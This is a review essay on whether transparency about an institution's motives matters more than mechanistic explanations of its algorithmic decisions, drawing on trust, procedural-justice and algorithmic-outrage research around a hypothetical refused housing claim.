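# Whether transparency about an institution's motives matters more than mechanistic explainability

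## What are the two kinds of transparency, and what would it mean for one to matter more?

Institutions increasingly use computer systems to decide who gets a benefit, which job applicants get an interview and what rules people must follow. These institutions can be transparent in two ways. They can explain how a system works, and they can show why they use it, giving outsiders enough information to judge whose interest it serves. Most research on trust in artificial intelligence has focused on explaining how systems work. *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) found that this research assumes people cannot trust what they do not understand. Research on courts, police and governments points instead to the motives of whoever is deciding. Which kind of transparency matters more depends partly on evidence and partly on what "matter" means.

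### A refused claim

In a hypothetical case, a man applies for housing support. The welfare agency runs his application through a scoring system bought from a private supplier and refuses him a week later. The agency could send him any of these four messages.

- A bare refusal: "We have refused your claim."
- A list of factors: "Our system scores every claim from 0 to 100 for the risk of an incorrect payment, and we refuse claims that score above 70. Yours scored 78. A mismatch between your declared income and your tax record added 41 points, two changes of address in a year added 22, and a late form added 15."
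- A statement of purpose: "We use the system so that support goes quickly to the people who qualify for it, and so that we can prevent fraud."
- Evidence of interest: "We pay the supplier a fixed fee, however many claims we refuse, and our own budget does not grow when we pay out less. An outside auditor picked 2,000 of last year's decisions and checked them. The system had refused 3 in every 100 people who qualified and paid 3 in every 100 who did not. The auditor has published the results."

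The list of factors is a mechanistic explanation, an account of how a system turns inputs into a decision. Such accounts range from a short list like this one to the detailed analyses of mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to identify the internal computations that produce the outputs of a neural network (a program that learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote). The claimant learns from the list that the income mismatch contributed most to the decision, but not why the agency set the threshold at 70 or why a late form should count as a sign of risk at all. As Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019) point out in *Transparency you can trust*, explaining how a decision came about does not by itself justify it.

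The statement of purpose gives the claimant a stated rationale, which is the reason an institution offers for what it does. The institution's motive is the aim it actually acts on. The two may well coincide, but an agency under orders to cut its spending by a tenth could just as easily send the same sentence, and the claimant could not tell the two agencies apart. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, see the same difficulty in the reasons agencies and firms give for secrecy. Decision-makers often argue that disclosure would help people game the system or would expose trade secrets. This is sometimes true, but the argument sometimes hides choices that put the decision-maker's interests ahead of the public's.

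Motive transparency is disclosure that lets outsiders judge an institution's motives, including disclosure of its incentives, commitments and record. Only the evidence of interest qualifies. This evidence includes the error rates, although they look like technical information. Suppose the auditor had found that the system refused 12 in every 100 people who qualified and paid only 1 in every 100 who did not. A reader might then suspect that the agency had tuned the system to protect its budget. Cofone and Strandburg propose that such lopsided errors, or large disparities between social groups, should create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the decision-maker can rebut by justifying the pattern. That seems about the right weight to give them, because bad data could produce the same pattern without a bad motive.

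The audit may also work as a costly signal, an action that reveals an institution's motives because one with other motives would lose too much by taking it. An agency determined to refuse people would be unlikely to let an outsider pick the cases and publish the findings. Similarly, Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009) note in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* that political leaders can show what type they are by accepting limits on their power or making sacrifices.

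It can be unclear whose motive is in question, because the agency, its supplier and the ministry above them may all want different things. According to *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, public-private partnerships of this kind are behind many systems in Italy, the UK, Germany and Poland, and they spread decisions across so many organisations that it can be hard to find one to hold to account.

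### Two models of trust

Most psychological research on trust in AI draws on a model of trust between people at work and a later adaptation of that model to machines, according to the review *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026).

The workplace model comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something important to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. How far a person trusts someone depends on that person's general readiness to trust and on three perceived qualities of the other party:

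- Ability is skill within some particular domain. A gifted analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer.
- Benevolence is a wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable. A firm that consistently pursues profit at all costs earns no credit for its consistency, unless the other person happens to share the principle.

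A lack of any one of them can undermine trust. Their example is an employee whose manager is able and honest but has no particular attachment to the employee. The employee may still hesitate to admit a mistake, since the manager might use the information in a way that helps the company but harms the employee.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It bases trust in machines on performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably. Process is how it operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers developed it and whether people are using it as the designers intended. Lee and See matched these to ability, integrity and benevolence, respectively, in the older model.

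The four messages then fall roughly as follows.

| Message | What it offers | Basis in Lee and See | Basis in Mayer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | Nothing beyond the result | None | None |
| List of factors | Mechanistic explanation | Process | Ability, perhaps integrity |
| Statement of purpose | Stated rationale | Purpose, as the agency describes it | A claim to benevolence |
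| Evidence of interest | Motive transparency | Purpose, and some performance | Integrity and benevolence, and some ability |

The match between process and integrity is weak. When a pilot judges an autopilot, the algorithm is the nearest thing the machine has to principles. But the claimant is judging an agency, and the scoring formula doesn't show whether the agency keeps its word. A mechanistic explanation could therefore raise his trust in the system without changing his trust in the agency.

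Benevolence is also narrower than motive. Mayer and colleagues note that "motives" can include things like a profit motive, which go beyond a person's orientation towards the one who trusts them. A welfare agency has no personal attachment to a claimant, so much of what the claimant wants to know about its motives concerns its integrity. Mayer and colleagues also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before there is much evidence of benevolence. Someone who deals with an agency once or twice in a lifetime may never get past that stage.

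The bases also affect one another. Lee and See expected people to infer a designer's intent from a system's internal mechanisms, and vice versa. A claimant who reads that a late form cost him 15 points may conclude that the agency is looking for excuses. This complicates experiments, because if showing people a list of factors changes their acceptance, it may also have changed their beliefs about motives.

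Lee and See give one reason to expect motives to matter more. They write that trust based on an understanding of an agent's motives will be less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance. But they took this idea from work by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna on close personal relationships, which are very different from a person's dealings with a benefits office. They also compare motives with performance, but compare neither with an understanding of process.

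### Trusting, accepting and complying

Studies in this field measure quite different things and call them all trust. Everett and colleagues distinguish actual trustworthiness (having the characteristics that make something worthy of trust) from perceived trustworthiness (people's impression of those characteristics). Both differ from the attitude of trust, which is a willingness to rely on someone or something under uncertainty, and from trusting behaviour, such as following a recommendation. Any of these can occur without the others. In one cross-cultural study they cite, people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones but adjusted their judgements about equally in response to advice from either.

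They also separate performance trust, in a system's reliability and ability, from moral trust, in its being ethical and sincere. This distinction is close to the one between mechanisms and motives, but questionnaires often blur it. One widely used scale combines "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" into a single score, so a study that reports only that score cannot show which kind of trust changed. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a 2025 review of public attitudes, cites an examination of 83 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that definitions of trust were often incomplete or missing.

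Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority has the right to decide and that they should obey it. Levi and colleagues trace this belief to two sources. One is the perceived trustworthiness of a government, which they divide into its leaders' motivations, its administrative competence and its performance. The other is procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how an authority makes a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the result. Motives are therefore one of several factors in perceived legitimacy. Levi and colleagues also stress that a government can have legitimacy and still use its power badly.

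Decision acceptance is willingness to go along with a decision, whether or not one likes it. It depends heavily on outcome favourability, which is how closely the decision matches what the person wanted. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2016), Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues found that outcome favourability was by far the strongest influence across 28 experiments on policy decisions. A fair test of the four messages therefore has to hold the refusal constant. It also has to allow for algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even where an algorithm does at least as well, because some claimants will object to the use of an algorithm whatever the agency writes.

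Compliance is doing what the decision requires. The claimant may comply, by not appealing, because he cannot afford a lawyer. He may accept the refusal because his income did go up, and still think the agency is callous. Or he may believe that the agency has the right to decide such claims, but think it got his wrong and appeal. An official who counts appeals could distinguish only the last case from the other two.

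### People who cannot choose

Lee and See's model grew out of work on operators, such as pilots and plant workers, who can switch the automation on or off and use it for their own goals. The claimant cannot switch the system on or off. Cofone and Strandburg use the term "decision-subjects" for people in his position, whose lives an algorithm affects, such as loan applicants and job candidates. Knowles and Richards likewise say that the general public are subject to AI rather than users of it.

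They object to applying the workplace model here because it ends with a person taking a risk, and so assumes that the person could decline. A customer who distrusts a product can choose not to buy it, and the maker will notice, but a claimant's distrust has very little effect on the agency. Mayer and colleagues had observed that people may cooperate without trust when they have no alternative. So behaviour is a poor guide to what decision-subjects think, and findings about users may not apply to them. In particular, learning a system's purpose can affect the two groups differently. An operator usually learns that the machine is for something he wants done, whereas a claimant may learn that the system exists to save money on people like him.

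Knowles and Richards go further and argue that public distrust of AI has little to do with failing to understand it. In their view, the public lacks a visible system of rules and enforcement that would make organisations behave. They argue this from sociological theory and do not test it, but it suggests that good motives may matter less than checks that would restrain bad ones.

### Three questions in one

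"Which kind of transparency matters more?" contains at least three questions, and they need different evidence.

One kind of transparency could matter more in the sense that it changes acceptance more. Experimenters can test this by giving people the same refusal with different messages and measuring how they respond. Disclosure can raise or lower acceptance. An agency that reveals a bonus for every refusal is more transparent about its motives but will probably lose acceptance. So an experiment that discloses only admirable motives measures the appeal of those motives along with the effect of disclosure. Karl and Jenny de Fine Licht take a position between the two kinds, arguing that justifications for decisions may be enough for perceived legitimacy, without the harms of full transparency. However, a justification is a stated rationale, and people may accept one that is false.

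One kind could also matter more because it gives people better grounds for trust, meaning that it helps them tell a trustworthy institution from an untrustworthy one. A message can win acceptance without doing this. The statement of purpose might reassure many claimants, but an untrustworthy agency could send the same statement. Evidence on whether explanations of a system's workings raise trust is mixed, but even a claimant who trusts the agency no more after reading the list of factors can check the income figure against his own records. The two kinds may also depend on each other. Felzmann and colleagues argue that people's judgements of an organisation's trustworthiness affect how much value they get from what it discloses. A claimant who thinks the agency lies has little reason to believe its list of factors.

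The remaining question is what institutions owe the people they decide about, which measurements of acceptance cannot settle. European data protection law, as Felzmann and colleagues summarise it, requires organisations to tell people who is processing their data, how, when, why and what for. This covers some of the mechanism and a stated purpose, but does not extend to evidence about motive. Public authorities may owe more than private organisations. Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy* that accurate and efficient decisions are not enough to make a public institution's use of machine learning democratically legitimate. They use legitimacy to mean having the right to decide, which does not depend on whether the claimant complains.

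## Does procedural justice research show that motives drive acceptance?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied why people accept decisions they dislike, mainly in courts, police encounters and workplaces. Their research on procedural justice is the main source of the idea that people care more about an authority's motives than about what it decides. People who think an authority means well are much more willing to accept its decisions. But most of the evidence comes from surveys, which cannot show whether believing in an authority's good motives makes people accept its decisions or is only correlated with acceptance. Experiments have found smaller effects, and few have varied motives.

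### From control to motives

The field began with a theory that had little to do with motives. In 1975 the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker proposed that litigants' satisfaction depends partly on how fair they think the process was, whatever the result. Their own data and later research strongly supported this, according to *What Is Procedural Justice*. Thibaut and Walker explained it in terms of control. Someone who takes a dispute to a judge gives up control over the decision but can keep some control over the process by choosing what evidence and arguments to present. In their view, litigants value that control because it makes a fair result more likely, and perhaps a favourable one.

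The chance to influence a decision does not fully explain why people value having a say in it. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) let some students comment on a work target only after the experimenter had set it, when it was too late to change it. Students who commented beforehand thought the procedure was fairest, followed by those who commented afterwards, and then those who had no say.

The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler developed a relational account that could explain such results. In their view, people look for neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives, and they value a fair procedure because it suggests that the authority and the group behind it value them. Suppose the agency that refused the housing claimant had first phoned him to ask about the mismatch in his income. He would have learned something about the agency's intentions from the call, even if it still refused him.

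The relational account includes motives in procedural justice. In *How Different Ethnic Groups React to Legal Authority*, Huo and Tyler (2000) found that white, African American and Latino residents of two Californian cities judged the fairness of police and courts on similar grounds. Residents considered an authority fair if it was unbiased, respectful and concerned about the individual's needs. Concern for someone's needs is a motive, so people who rated a procedure as fair in this research may partly have been judging motives.

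Fairness heuristic theory explains why people would judge motives in this roundabout way. A heuristic is a mental shortcut. According to van den Bos, in *Trust in Social Institutions*, it takes long experience to be sure that an institution means well, and most people don't have it. But they can tell from one or two encounters whether an official treats them fairly. So they use fair treatment as a substitute for the knowledge they lack, and extend their judgement of the official to the institution. (An institution with bad motives could of course exploit this.)

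The theory implies that people who already know whether an authority deserves trust should rely less on the shortcut. Van den Bos, Wilke and Lind (1998) found this in an experiment. Participants who knew nothing about an authority's trustworthiness were more satisfied with their outcome if the authority had let them express an opinion. Having a say made much less difference to participants who had learned that the authority was trustworthy or untrustworthy. Good evidence about motives might therefore partly substitute for fair treatment when people judge an outcome.

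### The California survey

Tyler and Degoey (1996), in a chapter on trust in organisational authorities, linked people's willingness to accept decisions to the motives they attribute to the decision-maker. The best-known data on the subject come from telephone interviews by Huo and Tyler's team in Los Angeles and Oakland in 1997 and 1998. The team interviewed 1,656 people who had recently dealt with the police or the courts (588 white, 512 Hispanic and 556 African American). Just over half had called the police for help, about a third had been stopped by them, and the rest had been to court. Tyler and Huo, in *Trust in the Law* (2002), used the survey to argue that people react mainly to whether an authority treats them with dignity and respect.

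*Trust and Law-Abidingness* (Tyler, 2001) presents data on motives. It distinguishes motive-based trust from calculative trust, which is confidence in one's prediction of what someone will do. A person with motive-based trust may not know what the police will do about a problem but expects them to act in good faith. The law sometimes makes a similar distinction. For example, company directors are not liable for losses from decisions they made in good faith.

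The interviewers asked people whether the officer or judge had considered their views, tried hard to do the right thing, taken their needs into account and cared about their concerns. They also asked whether people trusted the officer or judge. Tyler combined the answers into a score for trust in motives, then used it to predict acceptance, together with scores for how fair and how favourable the outcome was. Each weight below shows how many standard deviations the predicted quantity rises when that score rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay the same.

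| What Tyler predicted | Trust in motives | Fairness of outcome | Favourability of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, everyone | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Acceptance, encounters people had not chosen | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Acceptance, minority men aged 18 to 25 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Legitimacy of the law and legal authorities | 0.50 | 0.15 | −0.07 |

On these figures, motives have about six times the weight of either measure of the outcome. The pattern is very consistent, even among the young men whom the police most often regard as difficult. If the weights reflected cause and effect, an agency that had to refuse many claims should worry far more about appearing to mean well than about anything else.

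But some of the 0.70 probably comes from the wording of the questions. Tyler's measure of acceptance included "I willingly accepted the decision", whether the person would like a similar situation handled the same way in future, and whether it "could have been handled better". Someone who thinks an officer didn't try very hard will almost inevitably say that the officer could have handled things better. That answer lowers the acceptance score even if the person went along with the decision without complaint.

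The survey also cannot separate motives from procedures. Its analysis of acceptance compares motives only with outcomes. Elsewhere Tyler reports that trust in motives, overall procedural fairness, quality of treatment and quality of decision-making were so closely related (an average correlation of 0.81) that it made sense to merge them into one index. This makes it very hard to tell whether people accepted a decision because they trusted the officer's motives or because they thought the procedure was fair. Tyler thinks procedural fairness leads to trust in motives, which it predicted with a weight of 0.77.

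The survey also doesn't compare benevolence with competence. Tyler's measure of the quality of decision-making comes closest to competence, but it covered honesty, equal treatment and reliance on facts. It predicted trust in motives less strongly than polite and respectful treatment did (0.30 against 0.55). An officer could score well on all of these and still be bad at solving burglaries. So the survey doesn't show whether people would more readily accept a well-meaning agency that makes many mistakes than a cold one that makes few.

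Finally, the interviews took place after the event, so someone who had already come to terms with a decision may have remembered the judge more kindly. An easy-going person may also both think well of judges and accept their decisions. Interviewing the same people more than once helps with the first problem. Grimes (2006) did this in *Organizing consent* during a dispute over a large land-use project, and found that people's assessments of procedural fairness affected both their trust in the authority and their willingness to accept the outcome. But repeated interviews cannot rule out that an unmeasured trait influenced both answers, and neither can the pandemic surveys that later used this theory.

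### What happens when experimenters change the procedure

Experiments that change the procedure itself can deal with this problem, but researchers had run few of them by 2009, when Esaiasson and colleagues surveyed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness. Only 52 of the articles reported such experiments. Three of those looked at decision acceptance, and no article systematically compared the two links that the theory needs.

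The first link runs from the actual procedure to people's belief that it was fair, and the second runs from that belief to acceptance. The gain in acceptance from a better procedure is the product of the two effects. Suppose that a better procedure raises perceived fairness by 0.3 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of perceived fairness raises acceptance by 0.4 standard deviations. Either effect would look respectable in a journal, but the better procedure raises acceptance by only 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 standard deviations, a change few officials would notice.

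Esaiasson and colleagues added outcome favourability to the model. People may accept a decision simply because they like the outcome. They may also think a procedure is fairer when it gives them what they want, and accept the decision partly for that reason.

They then ran 28 experiments in Sweden. In most of the vignette experiments, participants imagined that their municipality was deciding whether to ban religious symbols in schools. The researchers varied who decided (experts, politicians or voters in a referendum) or how they decided, and whether the decision matched what the participant wanted. In nine field experiments, they gave high school classes real money, about $290 on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration.

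In the first experiment, with 312 adults, a referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285 on the study's scale compared with a decision by experts, and each unit of perceived fairness raised acceptance by 0.378. The referendum therefore raised acceptance by 0.108 through perceived fairness, but a tiny negative effect apart from fairness brought the total to 0.097. Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by 0.397, about four times as much. In a later experiment on banning begging, a live controversy at the time, with a random sample of 1,001 adults, the preferred outcome raised acceptance by 0.416. The effect of the procedure was 0.024, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

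The outcome also affected people's judgement of the procedure in 25 of the 27 main experiments. Losers thought the same procedure less fair than winners did. So when people who accepted a decision also say in a survey that the process was fair, winning may partly explain their answer.

Imagined decisions may exaggerate the importance of winning. Tyler argues that people expect to react mainly to the outcome, but react mainly to the process once they have been through it. The Swedish data partly support this. In the two vignette experiments about the money for charity or a celebration, the outcome changed acceptance by 0.51 and 0.53. In the three field experiments that compared the same procedures with real money, it changed acceptance by only 0.16 to 0.26. The vignette groups were small, at 57 and 65 students, but the gap is large. However, the procedures had very little effect in the field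 experiments either, between −0.04 and 0.07. Real experience seems to have reduced the effect of the outcome without increasing that of the procedure.

These experiments are also limited evidence against the importance of motives, because they mostly varied procedures that reveal little about anyone's motives. An institution can have good intentions whether it decides by referendum or by expert panel. In the experiment that came closest to testing motives, the supposedly neutral person running a class vote either respected the result or took the losing side and made the class vote again. Neutral behaviour raised acceptance by 0.135 compared with biased behaviour, the largest effect of any change within one type of procedure, ahead of secret ballots, higher turnout and a chance to discuss the issue first. This suggests that people care more about visible favouritism than about most details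 of institutional design, although the outcome had a larger effect (0.249) and this was one experiment with 210 students.

Esaiasson and colleagues limit their conclusion to policy decisions, such as a tax rise, which affect many people at once. Most procedural justice research concerns decisions about individuals, such as a refused building permit or a police stop, and there are reasons to expect procedures to matter more in those. The housing claimant's case is also an individual decision. However, Esaiasson and colleagues note that many laboratory experiments on individual decisions have also found that outcomes matter far more than procedures. The experimenters often treated this finding only as a sign that participants had understood the outcome.

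They are also consistent with a slower effect, in which fair procedures build trust in an authority over the years without making any single decision easier to accept. That would fit the observation in *Governing amid Diversity* that procedures have especially strong effects on how people evaluate authorities and the institutions they represent. If so, an agency could earn more trust through fair procedures and still receive just as many complaints about each refusal.

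### Trials of fair treatment by police

Police trials test the theory on real decisions about individuals. In Queensland, Australia, Mazerolle and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations to usual practice or to a script based on procedural justice. Officers using the script explained that they had stopped drivers at random and wanted to prevent deaths on the road, asked for drivers' views, and thanked them. These drivers thought the encounter was fairer, and had a better opinion of the police in general, than drivers who got the usual test. However, only about 13% of drivers returned the questionnaire. The script also combined a stated rationale with courtesy and a chance to speak, so the rationale's separate effect is unknown.

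MacQueen and Bradford (2015) tried a similar approach with road police in Scotland and got the opposite result. Drivers' satisfaction and their trust in the officers fell relative to the comparison group. Officers later told the researchers that communication within the force was poor and that they felt their own organisation treated them unfairly. An officer who resents a script may sound insincere when reading it.

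The most ambitious trial took place at 120 crime hot spots in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Weisburd and colleagues (2022) gave some officers a week of intensive training in procedural justice and compared them with officers who did not receive it. The trained officers treated people more fairly when observers watched them, and made far fewer arrests. Crime fell by about 14 per cent relative to the comparison areas, and residents were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force. Yet residents' ratings of police fairness and legitimacy did not differ significantly between the two groups. According to the theory, fair treatment works by changing those beliefs. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the training works than that it works in this way, although many of the residents may never have met the officers.

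The criminologists Nagin and Telep (2017) had already raised this problem in a review of the research. They accepted that people who think the police are fair tend to obey the law, but argued that no one had shown that changing how officers behave alters those perceptions and, through them, compliance. A person's neighbourhood or upbringing might shape both their view of the police and their compliance. Tyler (2017) called this a rush to judgement and pointed to evidence from other settings, including experiments, that supports the causal links. Such experiments do exist, but the Swedish ones show that much of the effect at the first link can fail to carry through to the second.

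### What people already believe about the authority

A few experiments have tested this more directly by varying what people believe about an authority's motives. *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions* (Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers, 2008) reports two. In the first, 128 Swedish students imagined competing for a job with a colleague from another department. A senior manager from the colleague's department would choose between them. The students read that this manager either often or never favoured people from that department. They then read that they could or could not argue their case, and that they did or did not get the job.

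The chance to speak raised acceptance from 5.94 to 6.61 on a seven-point scale when the manager had a reputation for being unbiased, but made no significant difference when the manager had a reputation for bias (6.44 without it and 6.00 with it). In the second experiment, which another 128 students did on a computer, a supervisor decided which of two workers would get a bonus prize. Again, being asked for an opinion affected people's intentions to protest only if the supervisor had a reputation for being unbiased.

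The manager's reputation changed whether the chance to speak affected acceptance, but it had almost no effect by itself. Averaged over the two procedures in the first experiment, acceptance was about 6.3 for the unbiased manager and 6.2 for the biased one. Ståhl and colleagues suggest that people dismiss a fair procedure as superficial or strategic if they doubt the intentions behind it. In earlier work they cite, accurate procedures similarly improved people's reactions to an evaluator only if they expected the evaluator to be unbiased. Matta, Sabey and colleagues (2020) likewise argue that employees ask why a supervisor treats them fairly, for instance whether the supervisor wants to be fair or only wants them to comply.

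This does not fully agree with the 1998 experiment on the fairness shortcut, in which a chance to speak mattered less to people who already knew they could trust the authority. The two experiments may have reassured people about different things. An impartial manager could still choose badly for lack of information, so people would have reason to argue their case. People who believe the authority will look after their interests anyway have less need to speak. In both experiments, though, having a say did little for people who had reason to distrust the authority.

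Prior trust also changes how people react to bad outcomes. Some earlier studies had found an especially bad reaction when both outcome and procedure were unfair, while others had found an especially good reaction when both were fair. *Trust in decision-making authorities dictates the form of the interactive relationship* (Bianchi, Brockner and colleagues, 2015) reports three studies in which the first pattern appeared among people who trusted the authority and the second among people who did not. People seem to respond most strongly when their treatment contradicts what they expected. A similarly titled working paper by Brockner, Bianchi and colleagues reports the same two patterns among employees for outcomes that are unfavourable rather than unfair. Esaiasson and colleagues looked for this interaction between outcome and perceived fairness and found none, so it may not extend to policy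 decisions.

If it does hold for benefit claims, fair treatment would help most among refused claimants who already trusted the agency, because it spares them the shock of an unfair refusal. It would help less with claimants who expected the worst, because the refusal itself confirms their expectation. An agency that hopes to win over its critics by improving its procedures may therefore be disappointed.

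The California interviews support the same conclusion. Minority respondents paid more attention to the outcome, and less to how the authority had treated them, if they felt less attached to American society. They also paid more attention to the outcome if the official belonged to a different ethnic group. Tyler found that people who already regarded the law as legitimate gave slightly more weight to trust and fairness when deciding whether to accept a decision.

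Good motives therefore seem to matter partly because they make people take a fair procedure at face value. An agency using this finding would first have to convince claimants that its motives are good. Ståhl and colleagues could skip that step because the students in their first experiment learned about the manager's reputation from coworkers in their own department, who had no reason to flatter a manager from another one. A benefits agency that vouched for itself would be much less convincing.

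## When a machine decides, do people still ask about motives?

Surveys and police trials leave it unclear whether beliefs about motives cause people to accept or reject decisions. Economists have tested this more directly by holding an outcome constant and changing only whether somebody chose it. People retaliate much less against a bad outcome that nobody chose. Similarly, people usually think a biased algorithm is less prejudiced than a biased person and get less angry at it. But an institution chose to use the algorithm, and people also object to algorithms for reasons that have little to do with anyone's motives.

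### Bad luck and bad intentions

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Many responders reject low offers, even though accepting any offer above zero would leave them with more money. They may dislike getting the smaller share, or want to punish the proposer for greed. Blount (1995), in *When social outcomes aren't fair*, separated these explanations by letting a random device make some of the offers. Responders accepted lower offers from the device than from a person.

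*Testing theories of fairness* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2008) points out some flaws in this comparison. Participants in Blount's human version had to decide as both proposer and responder before they knew which role would count, while those in the random version did not. Having just made an offer may change how someone judges other people's offers. In one condition the experimenters also secretly made the proposals, and some participants may have noticed.

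Falk and his co-authors ran a different game with 112 students in Zurich. Two players start with 12 points each, and each point is worth one Swiss franc. The first player can take up to 6 points from the second or give up to 6, and the experimenters triple any gift. The second player can then send points back or pay to punish the first, who loses three points for every point the second spends. They play only once, so a selfish second player would do neither.

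In one version, the first player chose the move. In the other, an experimenter determined it by rolling dice in front of the second player. The odds matched the choices people had made in an earlier experiment, and second players saw these figures in both versions, so they had the same reasons to expect a generous or a greedy move. The table shows the average number of points the first player gained or lost from the second player's response.

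| First player's move | Response when the player chose | Response when dice chose |
|---|---|---|
| Took 6 points | −8.09 | −1.43 |
| Neither gave nor took | −0.88 | −0.78 |
| Gave 6 points | +6.55 | +1.39 |

Across all the moves, each extra point of generosity improved the second player's response by about 1.2 points when the first player had chosen the move and 0.3 points when the dice had. So roughly three-quarters of the reaction depended on somebody having chosen the outcome, and the rest was a reaction to the outcome itself. All the second players reacted in some way to a human choice, but 30 per cent of them didn't react to the dice at all.

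People also look at what else the decision-maker could have done. Falk and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which some proposers offered 2 points out of 10 and kept 8. Responders rejected this offer 44 per cent of the time when the proposer could have split the points equally, but 9 per cent when the only alternative was to keep everything. This may be why politicians and business leaders often claim that there is no alternative.

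An agency that blames its computer for a refusal is making much the same claim. But the agency bought the computer and could replace it or change its threshold, whereas the players in Zurich had no control over the dice. In another experiment that Falk and his co-authors cite, changing the odds of a random procedure changed how fair people thought it was. Someone who thinks the agency set the odds against claimants may not see a refusal as bad luck.

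### Less anger at a biased algorithm

The players in Zurich knew whether somebody had chosen to take their money, but they had to guess why. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, asked about motives directly. They based their scenario on a recruitment tool that Amazon developed and then scrapped because it penalised women's applications. In it, an audit finds that a technology company hires almost no women because their applications systematically get lower ratings. Half of the participants read that a human resources specialist rated the applications, and half that a self-learning algorithm did.

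Among 770 Americans, outrage at the specialist averaged 73 out of 100, compared with 61 for the algorithm. Participants thought prejudice motivated the specialist more (75 against 59), and once the researchers controlled for this, the difference in outrage disappeared. They had found no significant difference among their first 240 recruits, so they registered a plan to recruit more. Five further studies also found less outrage at algorithms, although the effect was fairly small (0.26 standard deviations) in the largest, which had about 1,500 participants chosen to resemble the British population.

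That analysis has the same weakness as Tyler's California survey, because people who are angry for some other reason may also see more prejudice. So the researchers ran another experiment, in which they varied what 783 participants knew about the algorithm's programmers. In one version the programmers worked for a company known for its hostility to women. In another they worked for a company founded by women, with equal numbers of male and female programmers on equal pay.

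| Who or what discriminated | Perceived prejudice (1–7) | Outrage (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm from the sexist company | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Algorithm, programmers not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Algorithm from the egalitarian company | 3.79 | 4.96 |

Replacing the human with an algorithm reduced outrage by 0.33 points, while changing the description of the programmers made a difference of 0.87 points. The algorithm did the same thing in every version, and participants learned nothing more about how it worked. This is good evidence that people still care about motives when a machine discriminates, and that they look for those motives in the people who made it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a description of a sexist company may make participants angrier about everything in the story. They could also reasonably treat the description as a clue to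 whether the bias was deliberate.

Knowing more about the technology may even make people less angry about a biased algorithm. At five Norwegian technology companies, Bigman and colleagues found that employees who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI were less outraged by a biased algorithm than by a biased person. Those who rated their knowledge low made no such distinction. The study had only 155 participants and relied on self-rated knowledge, but it raises the possibility that mechanistic explanations sometimes calm people by making a malicious motive seem less likely.

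People don't always think algorithms are less prejudiced than humans. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a 2022 conference poster by Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, reported four studies with 1,252 participants, who thought sexism motivated an algorithm more than it motivated a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so the contradiction is unlikely to come from rival groups of researchers. In both projects, the perceived motive helped explain how people judged the discriminator. It is still unclear when people will see an algorithm as more prejudiced than a human.

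### Harm and intention

In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) looked beyond discrimination. They gave 5,904 Americans dozens of scenarios, including car accidents, surveillance and plagiarism, and randomly told them that either a person or a machine had acted. They concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* describes a statistical model in which people's judgement of a machine depends almost entirely on how much harm they think it did, while their judgement of a human depends on harm multiplied by intention. A driver who hits someone in a clear accident has caused great harm with little intention, so the product is small and people are forgiving. They are less forgiving of a self-driving car that does the same. When a hiring decision is biased,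 people tend to suspect that a human meant it, so they judge the human more harshly than a machine. People also gave humans more credit than machines for correcting a bias.

The rule has exceptions. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes an experiment that fits it, in which people expected a robot to sacrifice one person to save four and judged a human less severely than a robot for refusing. But when Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, the difference was slight and not statistically significant. Their participants were also reading about imaginary events, so none had lost a job or a benefit because of the decisions they judged.

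If the rule holds for benefit claims, the housing claimant would judge the scoring system mainly by its mistakes and the agency by its intentions. The audit in the fourth message would help him judge both, while a list of factors would help him little beyond his own case.

### Does the institution get the blame?

If people are less angry at an algorithm than they would be at a person, they might be angry at the institution that uses it instead. Hidalgo and colleagues found some support for this, since delegating work to AI tended to concentrate responsibility higher up the chain of command.

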